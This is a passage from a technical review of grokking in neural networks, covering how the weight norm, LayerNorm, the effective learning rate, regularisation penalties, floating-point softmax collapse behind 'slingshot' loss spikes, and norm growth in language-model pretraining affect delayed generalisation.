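Two other experiments limit this explanation. With squared error, the training targets fix the size of the outputs, yet raising the norm by 15% still lengthened grokking time by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, so some of the effect must have another source. In a transformer without normalization layers, a higher temperature again shortened the delay, from 16,112 to 3,462 steps. But the network held at the higher norm had smaller logits than the baseline when it grokked (165 against 208), the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Truong attributes this to the transformer's erratic logit growth and reports no recovery percentage for it.

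Logit size is also relevant to why the delay curve flattens at high norms. When logits are large enough, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's gradient to exactly zero, which is called softmax collapse. Truong repeated two of the clamped settings in 64-bit arithmetic. At 1.15 times the critical norm, there was no softmax collapse, and the 32-bit and 64-bit results agreed. At 1.25 times, the exponential predicts grokking near step 28,000. The 32-bit networks showed collapse on 31% of training examples and grokked near step 25,000, but the 64-bit networks had not grokked by step 60,000.

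Rounding error may therefore have made grokking artificially early at the highest clamped norms, including 1.30. If so, the true delay rises faster than the exponential at high norms instead of flattening. This possibility also weakens the claim that these networks grok at any norm, which depends on the results at the highest clamped norms.

### What LayerNorm changes

Many transformers use LayerNorm, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size. Doubling the weights that produce such a vector leaves LayerNorm's output the same, so those weights can grow or shrink without changing what the network computes.

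In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total weight norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training-set sizes, while the norm of the unembedding, the final matrix that turns activations into logits, varied by only 3–5%. The unembedding comes after the last LayerNorm, so its size still affects the logits. But clamping it above its usual norm delayed grokking at most about twofold, and clamping earlier layers had a similar effect.

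Removing LayerNorm restored the strong dependence on total norm. The median grokking time was 718 steps at 0.85 times the critical norm, 6,608 at the critical norm and 73,966 at 1.15 times it. This gives an exponent of about 15, twice that of the fully connected network. The growth again flattened at the high end of the range. At 1.20 times the critical norm, grokking took 99,920 steps, about 64% of what the exponential predicts.

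The total norm is therefore hard to interpret in a network with LayerNorm, because it combines weights whose size affects the outputs with weights whose size does not. Two such networks can compute the same function with very different total norms. The unembedding's norm is better to record, though the clamp experiments give little reason to expect that it controls the delay.

### The effective learning rate

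A higher norm also means that each Adam step turns the weight vector through a smaller angle, because Adam's steps are about the same size whether the weights are large or small. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, by Lyle and colleagues, proposes that this relative step size matters more than the norm itself. The "effective learning rate" is the learning rate divided by the norm for Adam, and by the squared norm for gradient descent.

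Lyle and colleagues trained transformers on 20% of the pairs in modular addition, using a range of learning rates and weight decays. Without LayerNorm, networks whose weights were periodically rescaled to their initial norm generalized quickly and consistently. Networks whose norm was free to change needed strong weight decay to do as well. Lyle and colleagues attribute the difference to a higher effective learning rate in the rescaled networks. But rescaling also kept the norm from growing, which limited the logits, so this comparison can't show which of the two effects was responsible.

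With LayerNorm, the rescaled networks failed to generalize at all. LayerNorm made the inputs to attention so large that each position attended to only a few others, and the networks could not shrink their attention matrices to compensate because the clamp fixed the weight norm. The networks generalized once Lyle and colleagues applied weight decay to LayerNorm's scale parameters, the trainable multipliers it applies after normalizing.

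In networks with this change, raising the learning rate could trigger grokking on demand. Training began at a learning rate too low for grokking. Raising it to 0.01 caused the network to grok, even after several hundred thousand steps, but raising it to 0.001 did not. This is strong evidence that the learning rate can affect whether a network groks within a given training run.

The results in the clamp table suggest that the effective learning rate does not fully explain the norm's effect. Raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times its critical value lowers the effective learning rate by 35%. If this caused the delay in grokking, raising the learning rate by half should undo it, but even an eightfold increase at a constant norm shortens the time to grok by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. A network at the highest norm with a learning rate of 0.008 has five times the effective learning rate of one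 at the lowest norm with 0.001, but takes 11 times as long to grok.

The effective learning rate therefore cannot explain most of the delay in this network, which has no LayerNorm. It may explain more in networks with LayerNorm, where the norm of weights that come before a normalization mainly affects their relative step size.

### Generalizing while the norm grows

Other researchers have tried to produce grokking while the norm rises. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, used the *Omnigrok* set-up for MNIST with a decay coefficient of 0.01. He then changed the loss L to

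L − δ Σ w²,

which rewards large weights. With δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the norm kept rising and the network still grokked.

Such a tiny reward can matter because ε dominates Adam's divisor once the gradients of the original loss are negligible, as happened in Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer network. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the reward then enlarges each weight by a fraction 0.04η per step, while weight decay shrinks it by only 0.01η. The norm can therefore grow after the network has fit its training images, even with weight decay.

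Golechha concludes that weight norms do not cause grokking. The result shows that a falling norm is not necessary for grokking in this set-up. But he found δ by manual search and did not compare delays across different rates of norm growth, so the experiment cannot show whether the rising norm slowed generalization. The paper also gives the loss as cross-entropy in the text but as squared error in the list of settings. The discrepancy matters because Truong found a weaker norm effect under squared error.

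In place of the norm, Golechha proposes three other measures, including absolute weight entropy:

H = −Σ |w| ln |w|.

H stayed flat while the network overfitted and fell sharply as it generalized, whether the norm was rising or falling. Unlike the entropy used to compute effective rank, H is calculated without dividing the values by their sum, so it depends on the overall scale of the weights. A weight of 0.1 contributes 0.23, a weight of 1 contributes 0, and a weight of 2 contributes −1.39. H can therefore fall because small weights shrink or because large ones grow, so a fair test has to compare networks with the same norm. Prakash and Martin also saw H fall when generalization collapsed.

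### Other penalties in place of weight decay

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with either an L1 penalty (on the sum of the absolute weights), which favours sparse solutions, or a nuclear-norm penalty (on the sum of the singular values), which favours low-rank ones. Both produced grokking on addition modulo 97, and grokking came later when the penalty was weaker. With the L1 penalty, the weight norm increased even as the network generalized.

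Under certain conditions, training provably fits the data first and then needs further time proportional to 1/(ηβ) to minimize the penalty, where η is the learning rate and β is the penalty's strength. If the solution with the smallest penalty is also the one that generalizes, the network groks. This result extends the earlier ones for weight decay to other penalties and explains why the norm can be misleading.

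For example, suppose a model has two weights, its only training example requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, and the correct answer is the sparse solution (0, 1). The weights have reached (4, −1), which fits the example. Weight decay moves them along the line of exact fits to the smallest-norm solution, (0.4, 0.8). The norm falls from 4.12 to 0.89, and the distance from the correct answer falls from 4.47 to 0.45, where it stays. An L1 penalty moves the weights past (0.4, 0.8) to (0, 1). Between those two points, the norm rises from 0.89 to 1 while the distance from the correct answer falls to zero.

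Notsawo and colleagues saw both outcomes in larger problems. In one, the task was to recover 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With an L1 penalty, the training error became tiny long before the error in the recovered numbers fell. With weight decay and large initial weights, the recovery error dropped abruptly as the norm fell, but it levelled off far from zero. They call this "grokking without understanding". It would count as grokking if the only criteria were a delayed drop in error and a falling norm.

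These results show that the weight norm is a poor marker of generalization when training uses another penalty. They don't conflict with the clamp experiments, because Notsawo and colleagues did not hold the norm at different values and compare the delays. A network that generalizes while its norm rises might still have generalized sooner with a lower norm.

### Sparse subnetworks with matched norms

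Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, 2023) tested whether the right set of connections matters more than the norm. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, removed the 60% of weights with the smallest absolute values, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. The resulting subnetwork, a "grokked ticket", generalized almost as soon as it fit the training data.

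Removing weights lowers the norm, so the experiments also included full networks with initial weights scaled down to match the ticket's norm. These networks took much longer to generalize than the ticket, so the lower norm alone did not explain the difference. Sparsity alone did not explain it either, because networks pruned before training by other methods did worse than the full network.

The result from Minegishi and colleagues is weaker evidence against the norm than it appears, because they matched the norms only at the start of training. The one-off rescaling experiments show that the effect of an initial norm soon fades, so ruling out the norm would require holding it equal throughout training. The ticket also has an advantage unrelated to norm or sparsity, because its connections were chosen using a network that had already solved the task.

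A further experiment avoids that advantage. Minegishi and colleagues started with a network that had only memorized the training data, then used that data to learn which weights to remove, without changing the rest. Average test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 passes through the training set. Ordinary training with weight decay did better, reaching 100% by pass 1,400. But the pruning result shows that a memorizing network can already contain most of a general solution. Pruning also lowers the norm, so the experiment does not rule out that the norm had an influence.

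### Setting the delay versus being required

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* seems to contradict the clamp experiments. The researchers trained a transformer on addition modulo 97. At the moment of memorization, they froze the norm in three runs and removed weight decay in three others. None of these six runs grokked, while all three unmodified runs did. The paper concludes that the norm has to fall for the model to grok.

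The contradiction may arise only because the frozen norm was so high. It was about 109, or 2.3 times the norm of roughly 48 at which the ordinary runs grokked, whereas the clamp experiments tested ratios only up to 1.3. If the exponential for the fully connected network held that far, which is doubtful, the delay would be more than 10,000 times as long, and in practice it would be indistinguishable from a complete failure to grok. Truong and colleagues made a similar mistake. At the lowest learning rate, none of their networks at 1.30 times the critical norm grokked within 20,000 steps, and they first concluded that the high norm prevented grokking. With 30,000 steps, most of them grokked.

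The norm can help cause the delay without being required for generalization. In small networks without LayerNorm, holding the norm at a higher value delays grokking. Under cross-entropy, much of that effect comes from larger logits, which an experimenter can change without changing the norm. Whether a high enough norm prevents grokking altogether is unresolved, especially given the 64-bit runs that had not grokked by step 60,000.

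A high weight norm in a single training run may be a reason to expect generalization to take longer, but only in comparison with similar networks on the same task.

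## Slingshot cycles and numerical precision

When a network trains with Adam and no weight decay, the norm of its last layer can move in cycles, and test accuracy sometimes jumps at the turning points. Experiments from 2026 trace these cycles to rounding error in the loss. Earlier, the cycles looked like a sign that the optimizer was moving the network towards solutions that generalize.

### The cycle

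Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay. The network fit its training set around step 300, but test accuracy started to rise only after step 100,000. Once the network had fit the training set, the norm of its last layer alternated between rapid growth and plateaus. The training loss stayed low while the norm grew, then spiked at the end of each growth phase, when the network got training examples wrong that it had already learned. The norm then levelled off, the loss came back down and the cycle started again. Thilak and colleagues call one full cycle a slingshot.

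They also measured how much each layer's activations changed per step, relative to their size. The activations barely changed while the norm grew, then changed rapidly at the spike and kept changing during the plateau. Test accuracy typically jumped at the same transition, so late learning seemed to happen around the spikes.

Slingshots appeared on all 18 arithmetic datasets tested, in image classifiers, and even in deep linear networks. Adam, AdamW and RMSProp produced them, but Adagrad and stochastic gradient descent did not. A transformer trained with gradient descent for 1.5 million steps, three times as long as the Adam runs, had no slingshots and never generalized.

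The most direct evidence that slingshots matter for generalization came from varying the constant ε in Adam's divisor. Smaller values gave more slingshot cycles and earlier grokking. With ε at 10⁻⁵, the network had no slingshots and still had not generalized after 500,000 steps. Thilak and colleagues concluded that, without explicit regularization, grokking happens almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots.

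However, a larger ε also slows late learning directly. When a weight's gradient is steady at 10⁻⁷, Adam moves the weight by 91% of the learning rate if ε is 10⁻⁸, but by only 1% if ε is 10⁻⁵. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports that too large an ε can by itself stop learning. The sweep therefore removed most of the late learning along with the spikes, so it cannot show that the spikes caused the generalization.

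### The curvature hypothesis

Thilak and colleagues suspected that slingshots come from the curvature of the loss. For a quadratic loss, they showed that a simplified adaptive optimizer is guaranteed to converge if the largest curvature is below 2ε/η, which is 0.00002 at their settings. For gradient descent, the limit is 2/η, or 2,000 at the same settings. An adaptive optimizer with a small ε might therefore settle only where the loss is almost flat, and be pushed out of regions with more curvature.

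The curvature along the direction of each update peaked when the norm switched from growth to plateau. But a large step would itself carry the network into a steeper region, so the spike could have caused the peak. The researchers acknowledged that they had no satisfactory theory.

### How a gradient rounds to zero

The explanation that later experiments support starts with how computers store numbers. Let d be the correct answer's logit margin, its lead over all the wrong answers combined:

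d = z_correct − ln Σ e^(z_wrong).

The network gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The gradient for the correct logit is this probability minus 1. As the network becomes more confident, e^(−d) shrinks until adding it to 1 changes nothing. The computed probability is then exactly 1, and both the loss and that gradient are exactly 0.

Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculates the threshold at which this happens. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so the addition loses anything smaller than 2⁻²⁴. The gradient disappears once d exceeds 24 ln 2 ≈ 16.6. The threshold is about 5.5 for the 16-bit format bf16 and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers.

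The gradients for the wrong answers stay nonzero because the computer can store very small numbers accurately if it does not add them to 1. The table shows a case with three possible answers and a margin of 17.3.

| Logit | Exact gradient | Gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (correct) | −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| −9 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| −9 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

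*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* named this softmax collapse and studied it as an obstacle to grokking. Once a network has fit its training data, its updates align closely with its weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. These updates mostly scale up the logits, which pushes the margins towards the threshold.

In a fully connected network trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in. Collapse came earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic, and earlier with less training data. With few enough examples, it came before test accuracy had improved at all, which would explain why grokking so often seems to need weight decay. In a network that was starting to generalize, cutting off the correct answers' gradients at epoch 6,000 halted learning in much the same way.

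Two remedies support this account. StableMax replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly, so a logit of 20 contributes 21 to the sum instead of 485 million. With this change, networks grokked without weight decay while their weight norm rose substantially. ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights. It let a transformer reach 100% test accuracy on subtraction within 400 steps, with almost no delay after fitting the training set.

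Softmax collapse explains why learning stops, but not why it sometimes restarts with a spike. The paper left the connection to slingshots open.

### From rounding error to a loss spike

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, supply the missing steps. (Their first author is not the Liu of *Omnigrok*.) The last layer has one row of weights for each possible answer, and the gradient for a row is that answer's logit gradient times the activations. In exact arithmetic the logit gradients sum to zero, so the average of the rows never moves. After collapse, they sum to q, the small probability that the network still gives to wrong answers. Each step then pushes the average row W away from the average activation h. The gradient that reaches the activations contains a matching error, which pushes h away from W. With K possible answers, gradient descent changes them by

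ΔW = −(ηq/K) h and Δh = −ηq W.

W and h end up pointing in opposite directions, and both grow by a factor of 1 + ηq/√K per step. This feedback loop is called numerical feature inflation. The derivation assumes that all answers are equally common and that the network has trained long enough for all examples with the same answer to have nearly the same activations.

Under gradient descent, the loop is too slow to matter. With 97 answers, a learning rate of 0.001 and q = 5 × 10⁻⁸, W and h would take over 100 billion steps to double. Adam speeds up the loop because its divisor shrinks with the gradients until the effective learning rate is η/ε. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, this rate is 100,000, and W and h double in about 1,400 steps.

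At first the inflation doesn't change any answers, because it shifts all of an example's logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. But examples with a larger q drift faster, so examples that share an answer spread apart. Eventually one example's margin falls back below the threshold, and its correct-answer gradient reappears.

Liu and colleagues estimate what Adam does next. Before the spike, the typical gradient is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The returning gradient is at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Adam's running mean of gradients rises to 1.46 × 10⁻⁸, and the square root of its running mean of squares rises to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. The step is then

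0.001 × 1.46 × 10⁻⁸ / (2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴.

This matches the updates they recorded in the last layer, which clustered around +0.0004 and −0.0004 at the spike. The same formula explains the average update before the spike, about 0.00001, less well, since even a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would give updates of about 0.0002. Most weights must have had much smaller gradients, or gradients that kept changing sign.

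A step of 0.0004 is not unusual for Adam early in training. Here many weights change by that much at once, and the inflated activations magnify the effect on the logits. The loss rises to the level of random guessing. Afterwards the activations and logits return to their earlier size, while the weight norms stay roughly the same. Liu and colleagues can only conjecture why the activations shrink, so the plateau is the least well explained part of the cycle.

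### Tests of the mechanism

They then changed one part of the mechanism at a time.

| Change | Effect on slingshots |
|---|---|
| Compute only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic | None occur |
| Subtract the mean logit gradient, so that the sum is zero again | None occur |
| Raise ε to 10⁻⁶ | Fewer |
| Raise ε to 10⁻⁵ | None occur |
| Add batch normalization just before the last layer | None occur |
| Add LayerNorm just before the last layer | They start earlier |
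| Switch to gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 once the loss is zero | One spike at about the usual time, then divergence |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the rounding explanation because they correct the arithmetic without changing the network or optimizer. The normalization results also fit this explanation. Batch normalization subtracts the average activation across examples, which is the quantity that inflates, whereas LayerNorm treats each example separately, so the examples can still drift together. The last row suggests that Adam matters because it can take huge steps, which would explain why gradient descent at ordinary learning rates has no slingshots.

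A further experiment separates slingshots from instability due to curvature. A network 20 units wide had loss spikes both early and late in training. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic removed the late spikes but not the early ones, which occurred while the curvature was still high. Liu and colleagues also prove that under cross-entropy the curvature tends to zero as the probabilities the network assigns to the training labels approach 1. This proof is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Adam in effect divides the curvature by the size of the gradients, which also tends to zero.

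Slingshots occurred in all 20 runs with four kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10, but not with ResNet-18. In ResNet-18, q kept falling quickly, which reportedly leaves the feedback loop no time to build up.

Rounding error may not be the only trigger for slingshots. A forum post, *the slingshot helps with learning*, describes them in small networks trained with hinge loss, which doesn't involve softmax. With hinge loss, an example's gradient is zero once its margin is large enough, so Adam's divisor could shrink in the same way without any rounding error. If so, slingshots need gradients that vanish and then abruptly return, and softmax collapse is one way to produce them.

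### The corrected cross-entropy and the default ε

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, repair the loss without higher precision. Standard code computes the correct answer's gradient as 1/(1 + e^(−d)) − 1. They compute the equivalent expression

−e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d)),

which stays accurate even when the denominator rounds to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic it works up to a margin of about 88, where e^(−d) itself becomes too small to store. The code in the first version of the paper could return invalid gradients when one logit was vastly larger than all the others, as Maaz discovered. Barron and colleagues have since corrected it and report that their experiments used different code.

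With the corrected loss, the slingshots disappeared. The margins also showed why slingshots are so common at Adam's default settings. With weight decay, a weight stops changing when

|g| / (|g| + ε) = λ|θ|,

where g is its gradient and θ its value. The left side stays close to 1 while the gradient is much larger than ε, so the weights keep growing. After memorization the gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−d), and growth stops roughly when the gradient has fallen to the size of ε. The margin therefore settles near ln(1/ε).

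With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the margin would settle at 18.4, just above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6, so the network reaches the threshold first. With an ε of 10⁻⁷, the margin settles at 16.1, just below the threshold. This holds only with weight decay. Without it, nothing stops the margins from growing, and Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots in modular addition at 10⁻⁷ as well.

Barron and colleagues tested the prediction with a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 31, with a decay coefficient of 1 and no LayerNorm. With the corrected loss, the final margins were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8 for ε of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, compared with predicted values of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. The table gives the average test accuracy.

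| Loss | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, 32-bit | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Standard, 32-bit | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Standard, 64-bit | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Zero-sum projection, 32-bit | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |
| StableMax, 32-bit | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

The 64-bit row is a good test of the theory. The standard loss works until ε reaches 10⁻¹⁶, where the predicted margin of 36.8 just exceeds the 64-bit threshold of 36.7. At that ε, the final margin reaches only 30.1, although the drop in accuracy is within the variation between seeds.

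The zero-sum projection, in the second row of Liu and colleagues' tests, stops the spikes but does not restore the correct gradient. With 31 possible answers, subtracting the mean recovers only 1/31 of the correct answer's missing gradient. The margin stalls near 19, and the network fails to generalize fully at the two smaller values of ε, so removing slingshots is not enough to restore normal learning.

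These runs also show that weight decay does not always prevent slingshots. Liu and colleagues argue that weight decay prevents them by keeping the margins below the threshold. Barron and colleagues found repeated spikes at a weight decay coefficient of 1, the value in the standard modular-addition run. They suggest that weight decay can trigger a spike by pulling a few examples back below the threshold after Adam's divisor has shrunk. They note that the study behind the standard run avoided the problem by computing its loss in 64-bit arithmetic.

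### Whether the spikes help generalization

In modular division without weight decay, the spikes seem to help. Liu and colleagues found that test accuracy jumped with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Thilak and colleagues found that the layers below the classifier turned further from their initial direction in runs with slingshots than in runs without.

In other settings, spikes are harmful. In the weight-decay runs described above, the standard loss reached 94% test accuracy at the default ε, while the corrected loss reached 100%. Accuracy with the standard loss varied by about five points between seeds, so the difference in final accuracy alone is modest evidence. But models also grokked faster with the corrected loss on all five seeds.

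The damage was much greater in a two-layer network that Barron and colleagues trained to compute a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay or LayerNorm. Test accuracy rose to 61% with both versions of the loss. The margin reached the threshold around step 1,250, and a single spike cut accuracy to 23% with the standard loss, while accuracy with the corrected loss kept rising to 85%. On a similar task, a³ + b, accuracy fell from 60% to 21%. These runs used an ε of 10⁻¹⁶, which allows far larger steps than the default, so spikes at the default ε may do less damage.

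The corrected run contradicts the strong form of Thilak and colleagues' claim, because the network generalized to 85% of unseen examples without weight decay or slingshots. The StableMax results are also evidence against it. Thilak and colleagues themselves found that weight decay led to comparable generalization much sooner and without clear slingshots, although training was still somewhat unstable.

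Barron and colleagues attribute the mixed results to how each network's norm is controlled. If a network has LayerNorm before its output and no weight decay, a spike that enlarges the weights below the LayerNorm only lowers their effective learning rate, which can help late in training. Weight decay already controls the norm, so a spike only disrupts learning. If a network has neither, larger weights change its outputs directly, and a spike can destroy what it has learned.

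This explanation is plausible but poorly tested. Barron and colleagues report no run of their own for the LayerNorm case. Liu and colleagues state that they switched LayerNorm off in their main modular-arithmetic experiments, yet they saw accuracy rise with each spike. But the settings they list are for runs of 100,000 steps, and the run that reached 100% accuracy lasted 500,000, so it may have differed in other ways. The explanation also fits poorly with Lyle and colleagues' finding that raising the learning rate can trigger grokking.

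A simpler possibility is that the spikes help only because rounding error has already stopped the network from learning. A spike moves the network out of softmax collapse and restores the missing gradients, so it learns something before it collapses again. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* makes a similar suggestion. On this view, a network with slingshots does better than one stuck in collapse, but a network with accurate gradients might do better than both. Repeating the modular-division runs with the corrected loss and comparing their test accuracy with the original runs would test this. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Barron and colleagues report this comparison.

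### What a cyclic norm indicates

A last-layer norm that alternates between growth and plateaus suggests that training has pushed the margins past the limit of numerical precision and that the optimizer can take very large steps once the gradients have almost vanished. This pattern is a poor guide to generalization, since test accuracy can rise or collapse at the spikes. Cycles can also appear when there is nothing to learn beyond the training set. Thilak and colleagues recorded them in image classifiers trained on only 200 images.

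Slingshots can occur even when the norm curve is smooth. In Liu and colleagues' fully connected networks, the loss spiked repeatedly while the last-layer norm rose continuously. The norm grew in steps only when they added LayerNorm before the last layer.

Rounding error can also speed up norm growth without causing spikes. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier with batches of 256 examples. After a million steps, about half the examples had a loss of exactly zero. The other half still supplied normal gradients, which kept Adam's divisor from shrinking enough to cause a spike. But the zero-loss examples continued to inflate the activations and logits. Parameter growth slowed considerably when the researchers subtracted the average row of the last layer or added batch normalization before it. In theory, norms grow only logarithmically after a network fits separable data, so faster growth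 may be a rounding effect rather than a sign of new learning.

The direction of the effect can differ in language models. Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter model on web text. At each step, about 4,000 of the 131,000 tokens had a loss of exactly zero, often because they came from predictable templates such as "example.org". After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit loss, so higher precision made the logits grow more. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the very unequal frequencies of words, which already give the last layer a large average row. That row and the average activation reinforce each other in the same direction, and rounding error partly counteracts this.

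It is therefore worth counting the training examples whose loss is exactly zero before interpreting a norm curve from late in training. If there are many, continuing training from a saved checkpoint with the corrected loss would show how much of the norm's movement comes from rounding.

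## Norm growth and attention saturation in language-model pretraining

In most grokking runs, the weight norm's late behaviour begins once the network has fit its training set. Large language models rarely fit theirs. They train on so much text that the loss gradient keeps moving the weights until training ends.

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured the norm of the encoder's weights, excluding embeddings, in 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm grew almost exactly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. It grew faster in later layers, but followed a square root in every layer. The norm also grew in all the smaller models they trained themselves, which had 38 million parameters.

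If each step were perpendicular to the current weights, the norm would grow as the square root of the number of steps. By Pythagoras, each step would increase the squared norm by the step's squared length, so after t steps of constant length d the norm would be about d√t. If the steps had pointed along the weights, the norm should have grown much faster. The cosine similarity between T5's steps and its weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards zero, which Merrill and colleagues take as support for perpendicular steps.

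A small cosine similarity can still affect norm growth. If a step is 1% as long as the weight vector, a similarity of just 0.005 adds as much to the squared norm as the step's squared length does. A random walk also produces a square-root curve, so the curve alone is not evidence that a model is learning.

### From larger weights to saturated attention

An attention head scores a pair of positions by taking the dot product of one position's query with the other's key and dividing by a constant. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. If every entry in the query and key matrices doubles while the inputs stay the same, every score quadruples.

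If a head attends to only two positions and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring position gets 73% of the attention. Doubling both the query and key matrices raises the gap to 4 and that share to 98%. Doubling them again raises the gap to 16 and leaves the other position with about one part in nine million. Positions with exactly equal scores keep equal shares however large the weights become.

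Merrill and colleagues call a network saturated if it behaves as it would with all its parameters scaled up without limit. They prove that a network approaches its saturated version if all its weights grow without bound at the same rate, up to a constant factor. Saturation interested them because saturated transformers are easier to analyze. A saturated attention head can pick out the best-matching position or average over tied positions, which is enough for some kinds of counting.

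To measure saturation, they multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and computed the cosine similarity between the network's representations before and after. In the final layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and another pretrained model, XLNet. It was 0.65 for RoBERTa, although it reached 0.94 one layer earlier. Untrained networks scored near zero, except T5, so its architecture may account for part of its high score.

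The small models all scored 1.00, meaning complete saturation. In those trained on newspaper text, most heads attended either to about one position or to about 41, the average number available. Complete saturation did not guarantee a good model. On Wikipedia text, two fully saturated versions of the small model had perplexities of 66 and 116.

### Where the argument fails

The proof requires the direction of the weights to settle. Merrill and colleagues point out that neighbouring T5 checkpoints became almost parallel, but that would happen anyway once the movement between checkpoints is short compared with the norm. If the norm doubles through random steps, the weight vector turns by about 60°. Merrill and colleagues themselves explain the norm's square-root growth by perpendicular steps, which makes it doubtful that the direction settles. Scaling a checkpoint up by 1,000 may therefore not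 show where further training would take it.

Many newer models also use query-key normalization, as Mingyu Li's grokking transformer does. It rescales every query and key to a standard length, so the size of the query and key weight matrices no longer affects the attention scores.

Weight decay can keep the norm from growing forever. Merrill and colleagues saw growth under AdamW with a decay coefficient of 0.01, but those runs made only one pass through a small dataset, and the norm takes much longer to level off at that setting.

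Attention in larger models can stay far from saturated, at least early in training. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) tracked attention entropy during this period in transformers with 774 million parameters, scaling it so that 1 means perfectly even attention and 0 means attention to a single position. Average entropy fell from 0.987 to 0.726. The largest attention weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174 on average, still well below the 1 expected in a saturated head with a single best match.

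### The equilibrium norm under AdamW

Let r be the root-mean-square (RMS) weight. Under AdamW, each gradient ends up moving a weight by about the learning rate η. If successive gradients are unrelated, r² grows by about η² per step. Weight decay shrinks r² by about 2ηλr². The two balance when

r = √(η / 2λ).

With a learning rate of η = 0.001 and a decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, r settles near 0.07. Quadrupling the learning rate doubles the equilibrium norm, and quadrupling the decay coefficient halves it. If both are raised by the same factor, the equilibrium norm stays the same but the network reaches it sooner. The approach takes roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is 5,000 at the original settings and 50,000 if the decay coefficient is 0.01 instead.

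Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, measured the separate contributions to the norm. The model had 70 million parameters and the architecture of Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. It trained on Wikipedia text for 20,000 steps with a decay coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate that peaked at 0.001. Ding split each change in the squared norm into three terms:

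- alignment, the part of the step that points along the current weights;
- injection, the squared length of the step;
- decay.

At step 250, alignment made up 93% of the three terms' summed absolute sizes, injection 5% and decay 2%. By the end, alignment and decay each made up about half. Ding interprets alignment as the learning signal.

Momentum offers a simpler explanation. AdamW steps along a running average of gradients that keeps 90% of its previous value, so each step partly repeats earlier steps, which are already in the weights. If the gradients were completely random, this repetition would account for 18/19 (95%) of the growth and injection for the remaining 5%. Ding's early figures are nearly the same. The table compares the measured RMS weight with that of a random walk that starts at 0.02 and uses Ding's learning-rate schedule and decay coefficient.

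| Step | Measured RMS weight | Random walk with decay |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.045 | 0.051 |
| 5,000 | 0.066 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| 20,000 | 0.087 | 0.086 |

From step 5,000 on, the random-walk calculation is within about 3% of the measurements, although it uses no information about the text. When Ding raised the learning rate tenfold, the peak weight scale rose about sixfold, compared with about sevenfold in the random walk. The model learned during these runs, but its norm would have been much the same if the gradients had been noise.

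The weight scale of the published Pythia models is harder to explain. In models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, it peaked after about 20,000 to 50,000 steps and then fell. For the smallest model, Ding's figures imply an RMS weight of about 0.043 at the peak, but a random walk with the settings Ding lists gives about 0.14. Either successive gradients partly cancelled or some other setting differed. The published models used far larger batches and more varied text than Ding's own runs, and either difference could matter.

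Ding suspects that the training text influences the weight scale. When training continued from a Pythia checkpoint on Wikipedia articles alone, the weight scale rose 2.6-fold and passed its original peak. Restarting with a higher learning rate could also raise it, so the test needs a matching control run on the original text.

The late fall in Pythia's norm resembles the fall seen in grokking runs, but the learning-rate schedule can account for it. The learning rate peaked at step 1,430 and then declined to a tenth of its maximum, which lowers the equilibrium norm by a factor of about 3.2. Ding divided the final weight scale by √(η/λ) and got 1.51 in one run and 0.22 in the published Pythia-70M, so the formula is a guide to how the norm scales with the settings, but not to its absolute value.

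### Attention entropy collapse

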